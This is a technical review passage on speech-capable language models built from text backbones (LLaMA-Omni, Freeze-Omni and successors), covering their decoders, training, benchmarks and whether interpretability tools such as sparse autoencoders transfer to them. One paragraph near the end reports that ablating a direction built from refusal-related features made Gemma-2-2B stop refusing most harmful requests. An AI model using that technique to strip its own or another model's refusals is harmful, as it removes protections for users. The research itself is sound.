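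Fang and colleagues varied the chunk size and measured the delay on one graphics card. They measured the word error rate between voice and text as in Gong's test of Mini-Omni, with Whisper-large-v3 as the recogniser. They scored naturalness with UTMOS, a model that predicts how listeners would rate a recording.

| Units per chunk | Delay before speech starts | Word error rate | UTMOS score |
|---|---|---|---|
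| 10 | 236 ms | 9.84% | 3.23 |
| 40 | 347 ms | 10.37% | 3.67 |
| 100 | 563 ms | 10.71% | 3.82 |
| Whole answer | 1,754 ms | 10.82% | 3.93 |

The language model and the speech decoder account for 206 milliseconds of the shortest delay, and the vocoder accounts for 30. Small chunks sound worse because the vocoder has to join more pieces. But their word error rate is slightly lower, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the vocoder handling short sequences more reliably. The speaking rate is about 2.7 words per second at every setting.

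### Fine-tuning first, freezing second

In stage one, Fang and colleagues train the adaptor and the Llama backbone to answer spoken questions in text. This training changes Llama's weights, so tools made for the original model may no longer work on it. In stage two, they freeze everything except the speech decoder, which they train with the CTC loss.

Because of this order, mistakes in pronunciation never change the backbone, and the decoder has to work with states trained only for choosing text. In that respect it resembles a very large probe. Its success shows that the final hidden state contains enough information to produce the right sounds, but not that Llama represents sound. Information about the next word would be enough, because the decoder could learn how each word is pronounced.

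The speech units also never go back into the backbone when the model runs, so under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the written answer is the same with the speech decoder switched off. In Mini-Omni, the audio tokens go back in and can change the later text. LLaMA-Omni's one-way design is convenient for activation patching, because a researcher can alter a hidden state on its way to the speech decoder and listen to the effect without changing the text.

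### The decoder receives the prediction, not the chosen word

The published algorithm also implies that the decoder is not directly given the token the program chooses, though Fang and colleagues do not test this. The state $c_i$ is computed before the program chooses token $y_i$ and holds the model's prediction for that token. The decoder receives only this state.

Under greedy decoding, this makes no difference in principle, because the state fully determines which token is chosen. All the paper's experiments use greedy decoding, but many chat systems sample tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose the answer so far is "You could hide it behind the", and the state gives "sofa" a probability of 60% and "couch" 40%. The text will read "couch" four times out of ten. The decoder receives the same state whichever word is picked, so its labels for those 25 copies must also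 be the same, and the voice may well say "sofa" when the text reads "couch".

The choice of "couch" can first affect the speech through the next state, $c_{i+1}$, which is the first computed with "couch" in the backbone's input. The decoder could in theory output blanks until it receives that state and then pronounce the right word. But $c_{i+1}$ is mainly used to predict the word after "couch" and may contain only weak information about "couch" itself.

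Training somewhat favors a decoder that waits. In stage two the backbone processes the reference answers, and the next word in a reference answer is not always the backbone's top prediction. When it isn't, the current state doesn't single out the word that the correct units belong to, so waiting would lower the loss. These cases are probably uncommon, because stage one has already trained the backbone on the same answers three times.

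A researcher could settle this by forcing the model to output its second most likely word at one position and transcribing the speech. The result would matter to anyone who keeps the written answer as a record of what the user heard. A mismatch between "sofa" and "couch" is harmless, but the text and speech could also differ on a date or a dose.

### Results on 199 spoken questions

Fang and colleagues tested LLaMA-Omni on 199 instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard collection of requests to chat models, leaving out mathematics and code. A speech synthesiser read the instructions aloud. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, relevance, fluency and suitability for spoken conversation. When LLaMA-Omni synthesised the whole answer at once, it scored 3.99 for its text and 3.47 for its speech, and the word error rate between the two was 10.82%.

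The comparison systems are the two half-cascades mentioned earlier, which both use a commercial synthesiser called Orca. The better one, built on the model SALMONN, scored 3.44 for text and 3.40 for speech. LLaMA-Omni's large lead in text almost disappears when the answers are spoken. Part of the text lead comes from style, because answers that suit conversation score higher. LLaMA-Omni was trained on short answers written for that purpose, whereas the other models often produce long explanations, some with numbered lists.

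The fall from 3.99 to 3.47 is hard to interpret because GPT-4o scores Whisper's transcript of the speech rather than the audio. As Fang and colleagues acknowledge, a word that Whisper transcribes wrongly lowers the score just as a word that LLaMA-Omni mispronounces does. Whisper transcribed the SALMONN system's speech with a word error rate of only 3.78%, which suggests that most of LLaMA-Omni's errors don't come from Whisper.

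The word error rate also depends on how the text is scored. Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMA-Omni 2*, report the original system again at 40 units per chunk. The delay, speech score and naturalness score are unchanged, but the word error rate is 5.95% instead of 10.37%. This time they normalised both texts first, which removes differences in punctuation and in how numbers are written. If the recordings were the same, as the matching scores suggest, more than 40% of the original "errors" were differences in spelling and format.

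Tests with short factual answers show a larger loss. On Llama Questions, LLaMA-Omni's text contained the right answer 67.7% of the time and its transcribed speech 49.0%. On Web Questions, the figures were 33.4% and 23.7%. Many of these answers are probably names, which are easy to mispronounce and easy for a recogniser to misspell, so these tests can't separate the two causes either.

Having people judge the speech directly avoids the problem of transcription. Five people compared LLaMA-Omni with two Orca systems on 20 questions each, at delays of roughly 350 to 420 milliseconds. For helpfulness, LLaMA-Omni won 48 of the 100 votes and lost 24 in the first comparison, and won 50 and lost 30 in the second. For naturalness, it won 42 and lost 38 in the first, and won 44 and lost 23 in the second. With so few questions and listeners, the result for naturalness is weak evidence of an advantage.

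### The cost of labelling everything at once

The same group later acknowledged that LLaMA-Omni's speech is often less natural and fluent than it could be, which they attribute to the limited capacity of non-autoregressive models. The problem may be that the decoder picks each unit independently, so it could begin the word "either" with one common pronunciation and end with the other. An autoregressive decoder avoids this because each new token depends on those before it. Training on a single synthetic voice probably reduces the problem for LLaMA-Omni, since one voice varies less than many.

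Other teams still reused the CTC decoder. *Lyra* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attached a two-layer version to a model that also processes images. *OpenOmni* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers it as a fast alternative to an autoregressive mode that sounds better but takes about five times as long. Luo and colleagues also found CTC training fragile. Their two-layer decoder for English and Chinese had a word error rate of 87.8% on clear English recordings. Adding a mixture-of-experts layer with four parallel sub-networks reduced the rate to 4.2%.

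### What LLaMA-Omni 2 changes

LLaMA-Omni 2 replaces the CTC decoder with an autoregressive one. Its backbones are Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion weights, and its encoder and adaptor follow the earlier design. The new speech decoder is a small language model that starts from the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 6,561 speech tokens added to its vocabulary. It produces 25 tokens for each second of speech. Another network turns these tokens into a spectrogram, which describes how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time, and a vocoder turns the spectrogram into a waveform.

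To start speaking before the text is complete, the decoder alternates between reading three text positions from the backbone and writing ten speech tokens. Ten speech tokens are 0.4 seconds of sound, while three text tokens usually take about 0.9 seconds to say. The text therefore gets further ahead of the speech with each round, which gives the decoder more of the upcoming words to draw on. When the text ends, the decoder writes the remaining speech without interruption.

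The decoder also receives the chosen token, which removes the gap between prediction and choice described above. For each position, a small network maps the hidden state to a vector $e^{\text{hid}}_i$, and the decoder's own embedding table supplies a vector $e^{\text{emb}}_i$ for the text token. A gate then mixes them:

$$g_i=\sigma\big(W_g[e^{\text{hid}}_i\,\Vert\,e^{\text{emb}}_i]+b_g\big),\qquad u_i=g_i\odot e^{\text{hid}}_i+(1-g_i)\odot e^{\text{emb}}_i$$

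The function $\sigma$ keeps every entry of $g_i$ between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. For each entry of the mixed vector $u_i$, the gate can give more weight to the state, which carries context, or to the token, which specifies the exact word.

Freeze-Omni had already given its decoder both hidden states and text tokens, and the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) explains the reasons for doing so in a similar design. A streaming decoder needs information about the tone of a sentence before the text is complete, which hidden states can provide. But these states mainly reflect meaning, so words that sound quite different, such as "sofa" and "couch", may have very similar states. The text token specifies which word to say. The speech generator in *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) still combines the two, adding text embeddings to projected hidden states without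 a gate.

Training follows the same order as before. Fang and colleagues first fine-tune the backbone to answer speech in text, and separately train the speech decoder to produce speech from text embeddings alone. They then freeze the backbone and train the gate and the decoder together. The data are 200,000 synthetic conversations, most with several turns.

On the same 199 questions, the version with 7 billion weights scored 4.28 for text and 4.15 for speech, a gap of 0.13, compared with 0.47 for the original system when streaming. The word error rate fell from 5.95% to 3.26%, and the UTMOS score rose from 3.67 to 4.19. The delay grew from 347 to 583 milliseconds.

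We can't tell how much of these gains came from autoregressive decoding, because the backbone, the speech tokens and the waveform generator also changed. Fang and colleagues credit the good naturalness scores to the network that produces the spectrogram. Their tests support this, since naturalness depended mainly on how many speech tokens that network received at a time. The score rose from 3.98 with five tokens to 4.32 with twenty.

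The new decoder also depends heavily on its preparation. The word error rate rose to 10.34% when Fang and colleagues skipped the training on reading text aloud, and to 80.65% when they started from random weights. The amount of conversation data mattered too. Cutting it from 200,000 conversations to 100,000 lowered the text score only from 4.28 to 4.19, but cutting it to 50,000 lowered the score to 3.02.

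The experiments on the decoder's input give the most direct evidence of what the hidden states contribute. Replacing the gate with addition raised the word error rate from 3.26% to 4.89%. Removing the text embeddings, so that the decoder received only hidden states as in the original LLaMA-Omni, raised it to 6.83%. The backbone used greedy decoding throughout, so its hidden states already determined the words, and sampling can't explain the difference. The states must have been harder for the decoder to use, either because they contain little information about sound or because the decoder had learned to generate speech from text embeddings and had only one pass through the data to adapt to hidden states.

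Fang and colleagues do not report the opposite test, with text embeddings and no hidden states. It would show whether the hidden states add anything to the speech that the text does not. If they don't, the decoder is in effect an ordinary speech synthesiser, and a researcher can predict almost everything about its output from the written answer.

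## Freeze-Omni leaves the language model unchanged

Freeze-Omni keeps the seven billion weights of its backbone, Alibaba's text model Qwen2-7B-Instruct, fixed throughout training, whereas LLaMA-Omni fine-tunes its backbone before freezing it. Training changes only the components around the backbone, mainly a speech encoder of about 350 million weights and a speech decoder of about 120 million. The released files are consistent with this. The checkpoint that Wang and colleagues published for speech input is 752 megabytes, too small to include the backbone, which needs about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Users therefore have to load Qwen2-7B-Instruct separately.

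### The case for freezing

Wang and colleagues want to avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities during fine-tuning. They estimate that preventing it would take on the order of a million hours of spoken questions and answers. They did not fine-tune a second copy of Freeze-Omni to measure the loss, so the evidence comes from later work on other models.

The most drastic result is for a very small model. Kubo, Sun and Tang (2026), in *Symbiotic Architecture for Post-Hoc Audio Extension of Frozen Language Models*, trained Qwen3-0.6B on audio tasks with low-rank adapters. This common form of fine-tuning leaves a weight matrix $W$ in place and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to it:

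$$W'=W+BA$$

The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 57.8% to 2.0%. Its score on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, fell from 47.3% to 38.2%. But the training was very narrow, as 90% of the mixture was audiobook transcription. Mini-Omni has a backbone of similar size and was trained on more varied data, so it probably lost less ability.

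*Unlocking Speech-Text Compositional Powers* (2026) reports less forgetting than expected in conventionally fine-tuned models, and suggests that this is because they received little extra training. This is in slight tension with the argument that scarce data causes forgetting. The two claims can both be true if forgetting happens when training is long enough to change the weights substantially but too narrow to exercise the old abilities.

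In *Preserving Speech-to-Text LLM Capabilities in Speech-to-Speech Generation*, Hu, Lu and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) compared frozen and updated backbones on equal data. They added a speech decoder to Phi-4-MM-7B, a model that already accepts speech and answers in text. With its backbone frozen, the model answered 66.2% of BigBench-Audio's spoken reasoning questions correctly in text. Two alternatives that updated the backbone through low-rank adapters scored 53.8% and 53.0%. On TriviaQA's trivia questions, they scored only one or two points below the frozen model, so reasoning seems to have suffered more than factual recall. But the alternatives also generate audio differently, which may explain some of the gap.

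In *FreezeEmpath*, Hong, Zhou and Feng (2026) compare their system, which keeps Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct frozen, with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-Omni 2, which fine-tunes its backbone. FreezeEmpath averaged 57.8% on three sets of spoken questions, and LLaMA-Omni 2 averaged 49.4%. Hong and colleagues credit the freezing, arguing that the two systems share the same structure and training data up to the written answer. But FreezeEmpath was also trained on Chinese instructions and emotional speech, and it was trained to reproduce its own backbone's answers. The scoring accepts any response that contains the right answer, which may favour a model that was not trained to give short answers.

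### Three stages for listening

Freeze-Omni processes speech in chunks of 160 milliseconds while the user is still talking. Each chunk becomes two vectors in the backbone's input.

Wang and colleagues first train the encoder by itself on speech recognition, using the CTC loss and 110,000 hours of transcribed Chinese and English speech.

The second stage connects the encoder to the backbone through the adaptor and trains the combination to output the same transcripts. Training backpropagates the error from the text head through the frozen backbone, but updates only the encoder, the adaptor and a few trainable vectors that signal the task. The encoder thus learns to produce vectors that make Qwen2 write the right words, though the loss doesn't require those vectors to resemble the words' embeddings.

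The third stage turns transcription into conversation. Wang and colleagues took 60,000 multi-turn dialogues from a public collection, had Qwen2 write new answers to the questions, and synthesised the questions in many voices. They drop the marker vectors and put a trainable prompt embedding $P$ before each question. The encoder, adaptor and backbone all stay fixed while $P$ learns to minimise

$$-\sum_i\log p\big(y_i\mid P,\,S,\,y_{<i}\big)$$

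where $S$ is the sequence of speech vectors and $y$ is Qwen2's own answer to the written question. (The formula leaves out the earlier turns.) Since the backbone could already give these answers, $P$ only has to make a spoken question have the same effect as a typed one. It does the work of an instruction such as "answer the following question", but its vectors need not match any words, so a researcher cannot simply read it.

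The frozen backbone transcribes well. After stage two, at the chunk size used in all later experiments, its word error rate was 3.8% on LibriSpeech test-clean and 9.8% on the harder test-other. A version with access to the whole recording before transcribing reached 3.2% and 7.7%, so streaming reduces accuracy somewhat.

Sounds other than words are harder to convey to a frozen language model. Kubo and colleagues also built a model in which they trained only the encoder and adaptor, as in Freeze-Omni's second stage. Its word error rate on test-clean was 2.3%, the same as with a fine-tuned backbone. But it got 62.6% of questions about everyday sounds wrong, compared with 45.4% for the fine-tuned version, and misidentified the recording location 52.9% of the time, compared with 32.7%. They conclude that adapting only the input gives limited control over a frozen model. Wang and colleagues trained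 Freeze-Omni only on speech paired with text, and leave emotion recognition and audio captioning to future work.

Hong and colleagues worked around part of the problem in FreezeEmpath, where a separate network condenses the speaker's tone into one vector, which the program places among the ordinary words in the prompt. With this vector, the frozen backbone named the emotion correctly 70.1% of the time on average across six test sets, more than any of the fine-tuned models in the comparison.

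### Three stages for speaking

Speech output also takes three stages. Wang and colleagues first train the single-codebook codec, on speech alone.

Next, the speech decoder learns to read text aloud. The program splits a sentence into Qwen2's tokens, looks up their vectors in Qwen2's frozen embedding table, and trains the decoder to predict the matching codec tokens. This stage doesn't use the backbone's layers, so it is ordinary speech synthesis, learned from about 3,000 hours of artificial speech. The decoder reads all the text vectors in a single pass and then writes codec tokens one at a time. Wang and colleagues call these two steps the non-autoregressive and autoregressive decoders, although both use the same weights.

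Qwen2's answers differ in style from the sentences in that training data, and the decoder sometimes makes mistakes on them. The third stage therefore adds a second network, the prefix decoder, which reads the backbone's hidden states. It learns from spoken versions of Qwen2's answers to the same 60,000 dialogues. Everything else stays frozen, including the speech decoder from the previous stage, so the prefix decoder influences the speech decoder through the key-value cache.

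In each layer of a transformer, every position $i$ computes two vectors, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. A later position $j$ computes a query $q_j$, compares it with the keys, and takes a weighted average of the values:

$$o_j=\sum_{i\le j}\alpha_{ji}\,v_i,\qquad \alpha_{ji}=\frac{\exp(q_j\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{m\le j}\exp(q_j\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key. The keys and values of earlier positions don't change as the sequence grows, so the program stores them instead of computing them again. This store is the key-value cache, and it contains everything that attention can retrieve about earlier positions. A network normally fills its own cache, but in Freeze-Omni the prefix decoder fills the first part of the speech decoder's:

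1. The backbone writes a chunk of text, split off at a sentence boundary, and passes on its tokens and hidden states.
2. The prefix decoder reads the hidden states in one pass and produces keys and values in each of its four layers.
3. The speech decoder reads the text tokens with those keys and values already in its cache, and adds its own.
4. The speech decoder writes codec tokens one by one, attending to both sets, and the codec turns every 40 tokens into one second of sound.

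The handover works because the two networks have the same number of layers and the same width, 896. The speech decoder gets the exact words from the text tokens, so it does not have to infer whether the word is "sofa" or "couch", as LLaMA-Omni's might.

Kubo and colleagues use the same mechanism on the input side. Their injector, a separate network, writes keys and values for a recording into every layer of a frozen Qwen3-0.6B. This lowered the error rate on the questions about everyday sounds from 62.6% to 47.1%, close to the fine-tuned model's 45.4%. A frozen network can evidently do much more when new information enters at every layer rather than only the first.

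### What the prefix contributes

Wang and colleagues tested the prefix decoder on 1,000 of the backbone's outputs. They synthesised each one with and without the prefix, transcribed the speech with a Mandarin recogniser and compared the transcript with the intended text. The speech decoder chose each codec token at random from the $k$ most probable ones (top-k sampling). At $k=2$, the prefix lowered the character error rate from 4.64% to 3.65%. The reduction was between 1.0 and 1.4 percentage points at every $k$ from 1 to 5.

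The experiment can't establish that the hidden states contain information about pronunciation that the text lacks, because adding the prefix changes two other things. It adds four layers of new weights, and those weights are trained on Qwen2's own answers, which the decoder without a prefix was never trained on. Wang and colleagues give the difference in style between those answers and the earlier training text as their reason for this stage. Adapting to Qwen2's style might alone improve the decoder by as much.

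A fairer comparison would be to train the same prefix decoder on the same answers, with text embeddings in place of hidden states. Another test would use activation patching to replace the prefix with one computed from a different answer while keeping the text tokens fixed. If the voice stayed the same, the speech decoder would be working from the text alone.

### Does Freeze-Omni answer as well as Qwen2?

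Wang and colleagues state that Freeze-Omni is as intelligent in speech as its backbone is in text, and they repeat the claim in the abstract of the 2025 ICML version. As evidence, they compare accuracy on three sets of factual questions, given to Freeze-Omni as speech and to its backbone, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, as text. For comparison, they quote published results for Moshi and its text backbone, Helium.

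| Question set | Qwen2, typed (%) | Freeze-Omni, spoken (%) | Loss (points) | Helium, typed (%) | Moshi, spoken (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Questions | 45.13 | 44.73 | 0.40 | 32.3 | 26.6 | 5.7 |
| Llama Questions | 77.67 | 72.00 | 5.67 | 75.0 | 62.3 | 12.7 |
| TriviaQA | 63.93 | 53.88 | 10.05 | 56.4 | 22.8 | 33.6 |

The claim that Freeze-Omni performs at the same level as its backbone, Qwen2, holds for Web Questions, where the difference is negligible. On Llama Questions, which has only 300 questions, Freeze-Omni answers 17 fewer correctly. On TriviaQA, the loss equals almost a sixth of the questions that Qwen2 answers correctly in text, which is hard to describe as the same level. Wang and colleagues point out that Freeze-Omni's losses are smaller than Moshi's. This is true on all three sets, but it doesn't show that Freeze-Omni matches its backbone.

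Benchmarks such as VoiceBench have found that speech models do worse with spoken input than with written input, and *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Speech Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this gap to catastrophic forgetting. Forgetting can't explain Freeze-Omni's losses, because its language model was frozen during training. Misheard names are a likely cause, since trivia questions are full of them and a synthetic American voice read these aloud. Qwen2 may also receive the right words but recall facts less well from speech vectors than from text. Giving Qwen2 a transcript of each recording would separate the two explanations, because a transcript contains the recognition errors but no speech vectors.

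These scores also don't measure Freeze-Omni's speech. Wang and colleagues computed accuracy from the output text, so a correct answer counts even if the model mispronounces it. LLaMA-Omni scored almost 19 points lower on Llama Questions when graded on its transcribed speech instead of its text, but there is no corresponding figure for Freeze-Omni here.

### Knowing when to speak

A spoken conversation has no "send" button, so the system has to work out when the user has finished. Wang and colleagues divide this task. An external voice-activity detector, a small program that distinguishes speech from silence, notices when somebody starts talking. From then on the audio goes to the model chunk by chunk. After the last vector of each chunk, a new classification layer reads the backbone's final hidden state and predicts one of three dialogue states:

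- State 0 means that the user is still speaking and the model should keep listening.
- State 1 means that the user has finished and the model should start a new answer, interrupting the current one if necessary.
- State 2 means that the user has finished but no interruption is needed, as after a murmur of agreement.

States 1 and 2 both stop the flow of audio into the model and reset the detector.

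The classification layer is trained in the third input stage, together with the prompt embedding. It is in effect a probe that the system uses to make decisions. If it predicts well, the hidden states of a text model contain information about whether a turn is over. This does not necessarily mean that Qwen2 detects falling pitch or a pause, since the words alone often show that a question is complete. The prompt embedding is trained on the same loss, so it may also have learned to make this information easier to read from the hidden states.

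Freeze-Omni runs several copies of the model on a server so that it can listen while it speaks. The server stores each user's caches separately from the models, so any free copy can process the next chunk for any user. One copy can keep generating an answer while another monitors the microphone.

Wang and colleagues measured an average of 745 milliseconds between the start of response generation and the first sound. Generating the first chunk of text takes 478 milliseconds, reading it into the speech decoder takes 15, generating the first 40 codec tokens takes 237, and converting them to sound takes 11. (These averages add up to 741, not 745.) In one case out of ten, the total exceeds about a second. These measurements exclude the 160 to 320 milliseconds the model needs to detect that the user has stopped, and 200 to 300 for the network. With those included, they expect about 1.2 seconds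 in real use. LLaMA-Omni can start speaking in 236 milliseconds, also excluding network delay, largely because it does not wait for a sentence of text and a full second of speech.

### A frozen backbone that takes turns word by word

By November 2026, researchers had extended the frozen approach to larger models and finer control of timing. In *An LLM Is All You Need*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) started from the Thinker of Qwen3-Omni, which has 30 billion weights. They converted it into a full-duplex system, which listens and speaks at the same time, in about 30 hours on a single graphics card. Unlike Qwen2, this model already understood speech from large-scale training on audio, so the 30 hours cover only the conversion.

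"Frozen" also has a weaker meaning in Chen and colleagues' model than in Freeze-Omni, where only the backbone's inputs are new. Of the 97.4 million weights that Chen and colleagues train, 13.4 million are low-rank adapters inside the backbone's attention layers. The original matrices keep their values, but the adapters add a learned correction to each, so the same input gives different hidden states. The other trained parts are an audio adaptor, a layer that merges the user's audio with the system's own words, and vectors for seventeen new tokens.

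Those tokens replace both the voice-activity detector and the classification layer. Every 80 milliseconds, the Thinker takes in a slice of the user's audio and outputs one token, either a piece of a word or a timing signal. One signal starts the system's turn, another ends it, thirteen mark pauses of different lengths, and two are padding. A hand-written state machine blocks any token that would make no sense at that moment. While the system is silent, for example, the model can only stay silent or start its turn. During its turn, it can continue with a word, pause or end the turn. The decision to speak comes from the same text head as the words, and a researcher can read it directly from the output.

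To keep this training from changing what the model says, Chen and colleagues add a penalty in the later stages:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t\lambda_t\big[-\log p(y_t)\big]+\beta\sum_{t\in\text{words}}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,p\big)$$

The first term trains the model to predict the correct tokens, with a weight $\lambda_t$ for each token type. The second measures how far the model's word predictions have moved from those of a reference copy from before the current training run. It does not apply to timing tokens, so the model can learn when to speak.

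The model still handled unfamiliar input badly, even though its weights were unchanged. An early version, trained on clean audio, scored 4.31 out of 5 on a small set of questions and 1.10 when the recordings contained faint room noise. In a follow-up experiment, the vectors for plain room noise were larger than those for speech, and the system was adding them to every word it generated. Training the audio adaptor and the merging layer on noisy recordings fixed the problem.

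The Talker receives only the Thinker's tokens and no hidden states, the reverse of what Freeze-Omni's prefix decoder does. Its word error rate on held-out dialogues was 8.8%, which Chen and colleagues consider inflated by missing spaces in the reference texts. The Talker does need to receive each word before it has to speak it. In a test with related Talkers, the error rate was almost four times as high when they received a word at the moment they had to speak it as when they received it four frames, or about a third of a second, earlier.

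Chen and colleagues compare their system with Freeze-Omni's published results on two versions of Full-Duplex-Bench, which tests turn-taking, and on InteractionBench, which also tests content.

| Test | Freeze-Omni | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks during a user's pause, recorded speech (lower is better) | 48.1% | 26.7% |
| Speaks once the user has finished | 33.6% | 99.7% |
| Delay before doing so | 0.95 s | 0.44 s |
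| Relevance of the answer after an interruption (0 to 5) | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Resumes speaking after a user's "mm-hm" | 80% | 24% |
| Spoken tasks passed | 8% | 26% |
| Answers consistent with a long conversation | 35% | 53% |

Freeze-Omni's weak point is turn-taking. It stayed silent about two thirds of the time when the user had finished and was waiting for a reply. When it did answer an interruption, its answers were more relevant, and it was much better at continuing to speak after the user murmured agreement.

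The last two rows come from InteractionBench, which the same five researchers created. They graded their own system on the Thinker's text rather than its speech. Even so, the commercial systems GPT-Realtime and Gemini Live passed 70% and 72% of the spoken tasks. Chen and colleagues do not test the unmodified Qwen3-Omni on these questions, so the low pass rate could reflect ability lost in the conversion, the difficulty of answering in real time, or both.

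## Whether tools made for the text model still work

Interpretability tools made for a text model may still work on a speech model built from it. A probe, sparse autoencoder (SAE) or steering vector depends on the weights that produced its training data, and Freeze-Omni's backbone has exactly the weights of Qwen2-7B-Instruct. LLaMA-Omni's backbone has changed, but such tools often remain usable after fine-tuning. The best-known evidence is from *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024), which found that SAEs trained on text models before any chat training worked almost as well on the chat versions. Speech training might also do little harm to these tools.

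The argument against reuse is that researchers have tested these tools mostly on hidden states produced by text. Speech training can change those states, and even with a frozen backbone, speech input can produce states that no written sentence would. Both arguments can be right about the same model, because the argument for reuse is mainly about weights, while this one also concerns inputs.

### What each tool needs

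In the table below, "unchanged" means the text model's version of a tool should run as it is. "Adapt" means the method still works, but the researcher has to choose new positions, outputs or strengths. "Refit" means retraining the tool on the speech model's own states. The entries are inferences from the three designs and tests on related models.

| Tool | Mini-Omni | LLaMA-Omni | Freeze-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
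| Logit lens | Adapt: eight heads | Unchanged for text, none for sound | Unchanged for text, none for sound |
| Activation patching | Adapt: pick a stream, allow for its delay | Adapt: align the recordings | Adapt: align the recordings |
| Probes | Refit | Refit if accuracy drops | Unchanged for typed questions; for spoken ones, refit if accuracy drops |
| SAEs | Refit | Refit if reconstruction or features change | Unchanged for typed questions; for spoken ones, refit if reconstruction or features change |
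| Steering vectors | Refit | Adapt: new strength | Unchanged for typed questions; for spoken ones, adapt the strength |

LLaMA-Omni and Freeze-Omni each have one text head, so the logit lens works for text as it does in any language model. Neither model has an equivalent lens for sound, because a separate decoder produces the audio. The next section covers what the logit lens shows at positions filled with speech.

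The public version of Mini-Omni has eight logit lenses on the same state, one for each output head, and their predictions refer to different moments. At step $s$, the text head predicts text token $s+1$, while audio head $k$ predicts a token of frame $s+1-k$. The audio predictions are also harder to interpret. A researcher can read the text token "Paris" but not entry 2,713 of an audio codebook, and turning that entry into sound takes all seven tokens of its frame, which the model generates over seven steps. Researchers can work around this by running the codec on speech with known sounds, grouping the tokens that tend to occur with each sound, and adding up the lens's probabilities within each group.

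Activation patching requires positions that match between the two inputs, which spoken questions rarely provide. Mini-Omni also feeds its generated audio tokens back in as input, so a patch that changes the sound can change the text a few steps later unless the researcher holds the generated tokens fixed.

Probes, SAEs and steering vectors made for Qwen2 still work in Freeze-Omni when the user types, because without the speech parts the model is Qwen2. When the user speaks, the speech vectors and the learned prompt embedding stay in the context, and every later position can attend to them, so even the hidden states at the written answer may differ from those in a typed conversation.

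This is easy to test in both Freeze-Omni and LLaMA-Omni. A researcher can give the model the same question in typed and spoken form, force the same written answer in both runs, and apply the tool only to the answer. The answer has the same tokens in both runs, so its positions match one to one even though the questions' positions don't.

### Public SAEs for the three backbones

LLaMA-Omni has the best supply of ready-made SAEs. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) released 256 of them for Llama-3.1-8B in *Llama Scope*, covering every layer and sublayer with about 32,000 or 128,000 features each. They trained the SAEs on the base model but also used 4,000 chat histories to test the residual-stream SAEs on the Instruct version, which LLaMA-Omni started from.

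The test replaces a layer's hidden states with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how much worse the model predicts text. With one of the larger SAEs at layer 15, the loss rose by 0.162 in the base model and by 0.090 in the Instruct version. He et al. warn that the smaller rise doesn't mean the SAE fits the Instruct version better, because chat text may be less sensitive to small errors. The SAEs still worked at every layer except the last, just before the final normalisation.

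That exception is a problem for studying LLaMA-Omni, because its speech decoder takes its input from the end of the backbone. A researcher who wants to know which features the decoder responds to would look there first, but the public SAEs for that layer fit poorly even before speech training.

Mini-Omni and Freeze-Omni are built on Qwen2 models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) offers SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares several popular open collections, which cover Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. None of these collections includes Qwen2. Kissane and colleagues released SAEs for the small Qwen1.5 model, but its weights differ from those of the Qwen2 models.

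The case for reusing SAEs is strongest for Freeze-Omni, but a suitable set may not exist. Training one on Qwen2-7B-Instruct would fill the gap for typed questions and provide a starting point for spoken ones. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible shortcut, which is to learn an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) between the residual streams of two language models and use it to transfer an SAE's weights from one to the other. The paper demonstrates this between models of different sizes, but the method is untested for transferring an SAE from a neighbouring Qwen generation to Qwen2.

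### What fine-tuning does to SAEs

The title of Kissane and colleagues' report includes "usually" because their SAEs did not always transfer. They transferred on Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-0.5B, but failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, where chat training had changed the weights unusually far. They also failed at the under 1% of positions where the hidden state has an extremely large norm. Most of these were places such as the start of the text or a line break.

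Training the Mistral SAE for another 5 million tokens on the chat model repaired it, making it about as good as a new one trained on 800 million. The same approach could adapt the Llama Scope SAEs to the states LLaMA-Omni produces from spoken questions.

Reconstruction is a weak test, though, because an SAE can reconstruct a changed model's states well using different features from those active in the original model. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) compared base and chat versions of six models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. SAEs trained on the base models reconstructed the chat models' states only about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models. But for tokens whose state had changed direction substantially, only 10 to 50% of the active features were the same in both versions.

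One study uses "feature drift" to mean that fine-tuning keeps the old concepts but changes when they become active. It compared the 64 features that responded most specifically to harmful requests in the base version of Gemma-2-2B with the 64 that did so in the chat version, and found only five in common. Removing a direction built from the chat model's 64 features made that model stop refusing most harmful requests. For LLaMA-Omni, the text-based descriptions of an SAE's features therefore need checking again, even if the SAE's reconstruction is good.

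Comparing raw hidden states can hide the change. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 examples of a logical inference task. At layer 22 of 26, the average cosine similarity between hidden states before and after fine-tuning was 0.960, where 1 means the same direction, but the similarity between their SAE features was 0.557. At layer 7, the figures were 0.996 and 0.874.

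Even at a cosine of 0.96, the part of the new vector at right angles to the old one is $\sqrt{1-0.96^2}=0.28$ times the new vector's length, which is enough to switch many features on or off. LLaMA-Omni's first stage may have caused more drift, since it used about 100 times as many examples as Chopra did and went through them three times. Different data and a larger model could still make its drift smaller, so the drift needs to be measured.

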